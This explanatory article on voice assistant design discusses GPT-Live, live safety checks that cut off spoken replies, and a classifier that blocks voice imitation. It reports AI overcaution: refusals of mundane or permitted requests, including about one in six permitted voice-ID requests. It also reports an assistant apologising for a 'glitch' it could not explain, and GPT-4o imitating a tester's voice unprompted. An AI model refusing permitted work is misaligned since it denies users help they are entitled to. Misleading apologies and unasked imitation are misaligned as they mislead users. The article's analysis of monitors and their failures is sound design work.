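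GPT-Live decides continuously whether to speak, so a plain instruction can replace the tool. OpenAI suggests telling an assistant that listens in the background to respond only when the user raises a supported topic or addresses it directly. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench, which covers background speech and remarks to other people. But OpenAI still warns on the *ChatGPT Voice* page that the assistant may respond when people are talking to one another. Users can ask it to wait until they want a response, though OpenAI says long pauses or background speech may still trigger one.

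### Hesitation sounds

OpenAI's guides are inconsistent about spoken hesitation. The Realtime guide recommends a preamble such as "I'll check that order now" when silence would make the assistant seem unresponsive, and advises against "Hmm..." and "Let me think...". An older part of the same guide approves "Let me see" and "One moment" while a text model prepares the answer, provided the filler doesn't suggest success or failure. *Prompting GPT-Live* includes a brainstorming partner with "little thinking pauses" and a debate partner who says "Hmm" to sound sceptical.

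The listening experiments mostly support the ban on fillers, since people hear an "uh" as doubt. "I'll check that order now" fills the same pause and tells the user what is happening. A persona that sounds unsure does little harm in a brainstorming session but would be a poor choice for questions about medication.

Backchannels, the short responses a listener gives while someone else is talking, need similar care. OpenAI's sample workout coach says "yeah" and "that's it" while the user talks, but its sample fractions tutor uses only backchannels that don't indicate whether the learner is right. An assistant that discusses medicines should follow the tutor's rule, because a user could mistake "yeah" for permission.

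### What the user hears when a safeguard cuts in

A prompt works only if the model follows it, so OpenAI runs separate checks on GPT-Live conversations. According to the system card, these check what the user says and what the model generates during the conversation. If the system detects potentially unsafe content, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. OpenAI also adapted ChatGPT's existing self-harm support, including referrals to crisis helplines, for voice conversations. Parents with linked accounts may get a notification if a teenager shows signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI doesn't report how often the system takes each measure or how often it does so by mistake.

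A system can check a whole written answer before showing it, but doing the same for a spoken answer makes the user wait, so a live check may have to stop a reply that the user has partly heard. For example, the assistant might begin, "Yes, two more is fine, as long as", before the system cuts it off and plays a message that it can't help with that. Because the message doesn't specify what is being refused, the user could reasonably conclude that the yes still stands and that the refusal applied to whatever came next.

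Word order affects how dangerous the fragment is. If the reply had started with "If your last dose was over six hours ago", an interruption after that clause would have left the wearer with a condition but no permission. Putting the condition first delays the answer by 3.6 seconds, which is worthwhile for medicine but not for a timer. The system could also retract its answer by saying "Please ignore that last answer", which takes two seconds. OpenAI's sample instruction for blocked requests doesn't have the model retract anything.

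A warning's wording can also change when one model speaks for another. The Realtime guide describes a model that receives a two-sentence message from a tool and sometimes paraphrases it or drops the last sentence. This supports the earlier worry about pill advice, since the condition or warning often comes last. OpenAI suggests labelling the text to be repeated word for word. For GPT-Live, it recommends that the application control playback when exact wording matters, which would suit a fixed safety message.

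When support resources are shown as text instead of spoken, the user can reread a helpline number and bystanders don't hear it. But ChatGPT lets people continue a voice conversation with the phone locked, so someone walking with earbuds in may never see the text. A spoken pointer, such as "There's a number on your phone", would take about two seconds.

Ending the call is the most drastic measure, and a user could easily mistake it for a fault. *ChatGPT Voice* lists reasons a call may end, including usage limits, the maximum session length and the limit on how much conversation the model can process, but it doesn't mention safety. Someone in distress whose call ended for safety reasons could look it up and conclude that they had run out of time, or feel that the assistant had hung up on them. The system card also describes monitors for biological and chemical risks that may "degrade user experience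 for repeated abuse", and a user might not be able to tell this degraded service from a bad connection.

These safeguards are not evidence of a legal duty. California's SB 243 covers how companion chatbots respond to people in crisis, but the system card doesn't cite it or any other law. The law's definitions determine whether it applies to a particular voice product, so a developer can't answer that question by copying OpenAI's safeguards.

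### "My guidelines won't let me talk about that"

Users of Advanced Voice Mode, which OpenAI plans to retire on December 11, 2026, have described how such interruptions sound. In *Losing the plot*, 0x4d44 describes using it on dark morning walks to practise Spanish with short stories. After about 45 minutes, replies began to cut off, and a different voice said "My guidelines won't let me talk about that" and offered to help with something else. This then happened about once a minute for the rest of the hour, although the stories were still about subjects like scarecrows and enchanted forests. The transcript contained more of the interrupted replies than the assistant had spoken aloud, so a user could find advice there that they had never heard.

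*My guidelines wont let me talk about that/ BUG*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from around October 2024, contains similar complaints about conversations on coding, physics and Italian practice. Several users said the usual voice then came back and apologised for a glitch. The model may have had no information about why the other voice had interrupted, and such an apology encourages the user to try again when the safeguard may stop the next reply too. Some users gave up on the conversation, and a few said they had cancelled their subscriptions or would. In *Frustration with Over-Censorship in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode*, others report refusals on mundane topics and trouble with translation.

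The complaints show how little the message explains, but not how common the interruptions were, because people post on such threads when something has gone wrong. "That" in the message could mean the user's question, the assistant's half-finished answer or something from ten minutes earlier, and a user who doesn't know which can't tell what to reword.

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which covers the model behind the original Advanced Voice Mode, acknowledges that its moderation could cause over-refusal in languages other than English. That fits the many complaints from language learners. In OpenAI's tests, where 1 would mean no over-refusal, GPT-4o scored 0.91 in audio and 0.89 in text, so the model itself was no more prone to refuse in speech than in text, at least when synthetic voices read the prompts. Along with the change of voice, this suggests that the interruptions came mostly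 from the separate checks.

The Model Spec doesn't specify how such checks should sound. It calls for the model to be explicit when it can't carry out an instruction, but OpenAI notes that the document describes the model and not the whole product. Users hear refusals from the model and from the rest of the product through the same earbuds, and have no reason to care about the difference.

### Refusals that exist only in audio

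Some requests are a problem only because the model can hear or speak. The GPT-4o card describes training the model not to identify people by their voices, since that could expose private individuals or help with surveillance. The model could still name the source of a famous quotation. For example, it should answer Abraham Lincoln if a stranger recites "four score and seven years ago", because the words identify the speech, but it should refuse to identify a celebrity reading a random sentence.

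Training raised the share of correct refusals from 83 to 98 percent and the share of permitted requests answered from 70 to 83 percent, but the model still refused about one in six permitted requests. The rule makes no exception for a blind person who asks "Who just came in?", though they have a better reason than most to want an answer. The assistant can at least refuse quickly and clearly by saying "I don't identify people by voice," which takes 2.8 seconds and doesn't suggest that asking again would help.

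OpenAI also distinguished between questions that can't be answered from a speaker's voice and those that might be. GPT-4o was meant to refuse to judge a speaker's intelligence, but to answer a question about accent with a hedge, such as "they sound like they have a British accent". Its combined accuracy on both kinds of question rose from 60 to 84 percent. The hedge suits speech because it is short and comes before the claim it qualifies.

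The other main case is voice imitation, which GPT-4o could do without being asked. During testing, it once shouted "No!" and continued in a voice similar to the tester's. OpenAI trained the model to use only preset voices and added a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to check whether the output matched the approved voice as the model spoke. If it didn't, the system blocked the output.

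In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and 96 percent of its alarms in English were correct. In use, false alarms could still outnumber correct ones and interrupt many harmless conversations. If half of the test conversations contained a wrong voice, the classifier flagged about 4 percent of the normal ones. At that rate, if only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a wrong voice, it would raise about 42 false alarms for every correct one. These figures are only an illustration, because OpenAI doesn't give the actual mix. Outside English, 95 percent of alarms were correct, so this classifier alone probably doesn't explain the language learners' complaints.

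GPT-Live keeps the restriction in ChatGPT, where it speaks only in predefined voices and has safeguards against imitating real people. Testers who tried to get it to clone or impersonate voices found that it generally complied with OpenAI's policy even before the company added further protections. Outside ChatGPT, however, developers can have a custom voice made from a recording if OpenAI approves. A listener who hears a familiar voice from a speaker therefore can't assume that the person is really talking, and should check any request to confirm a payment some other way.
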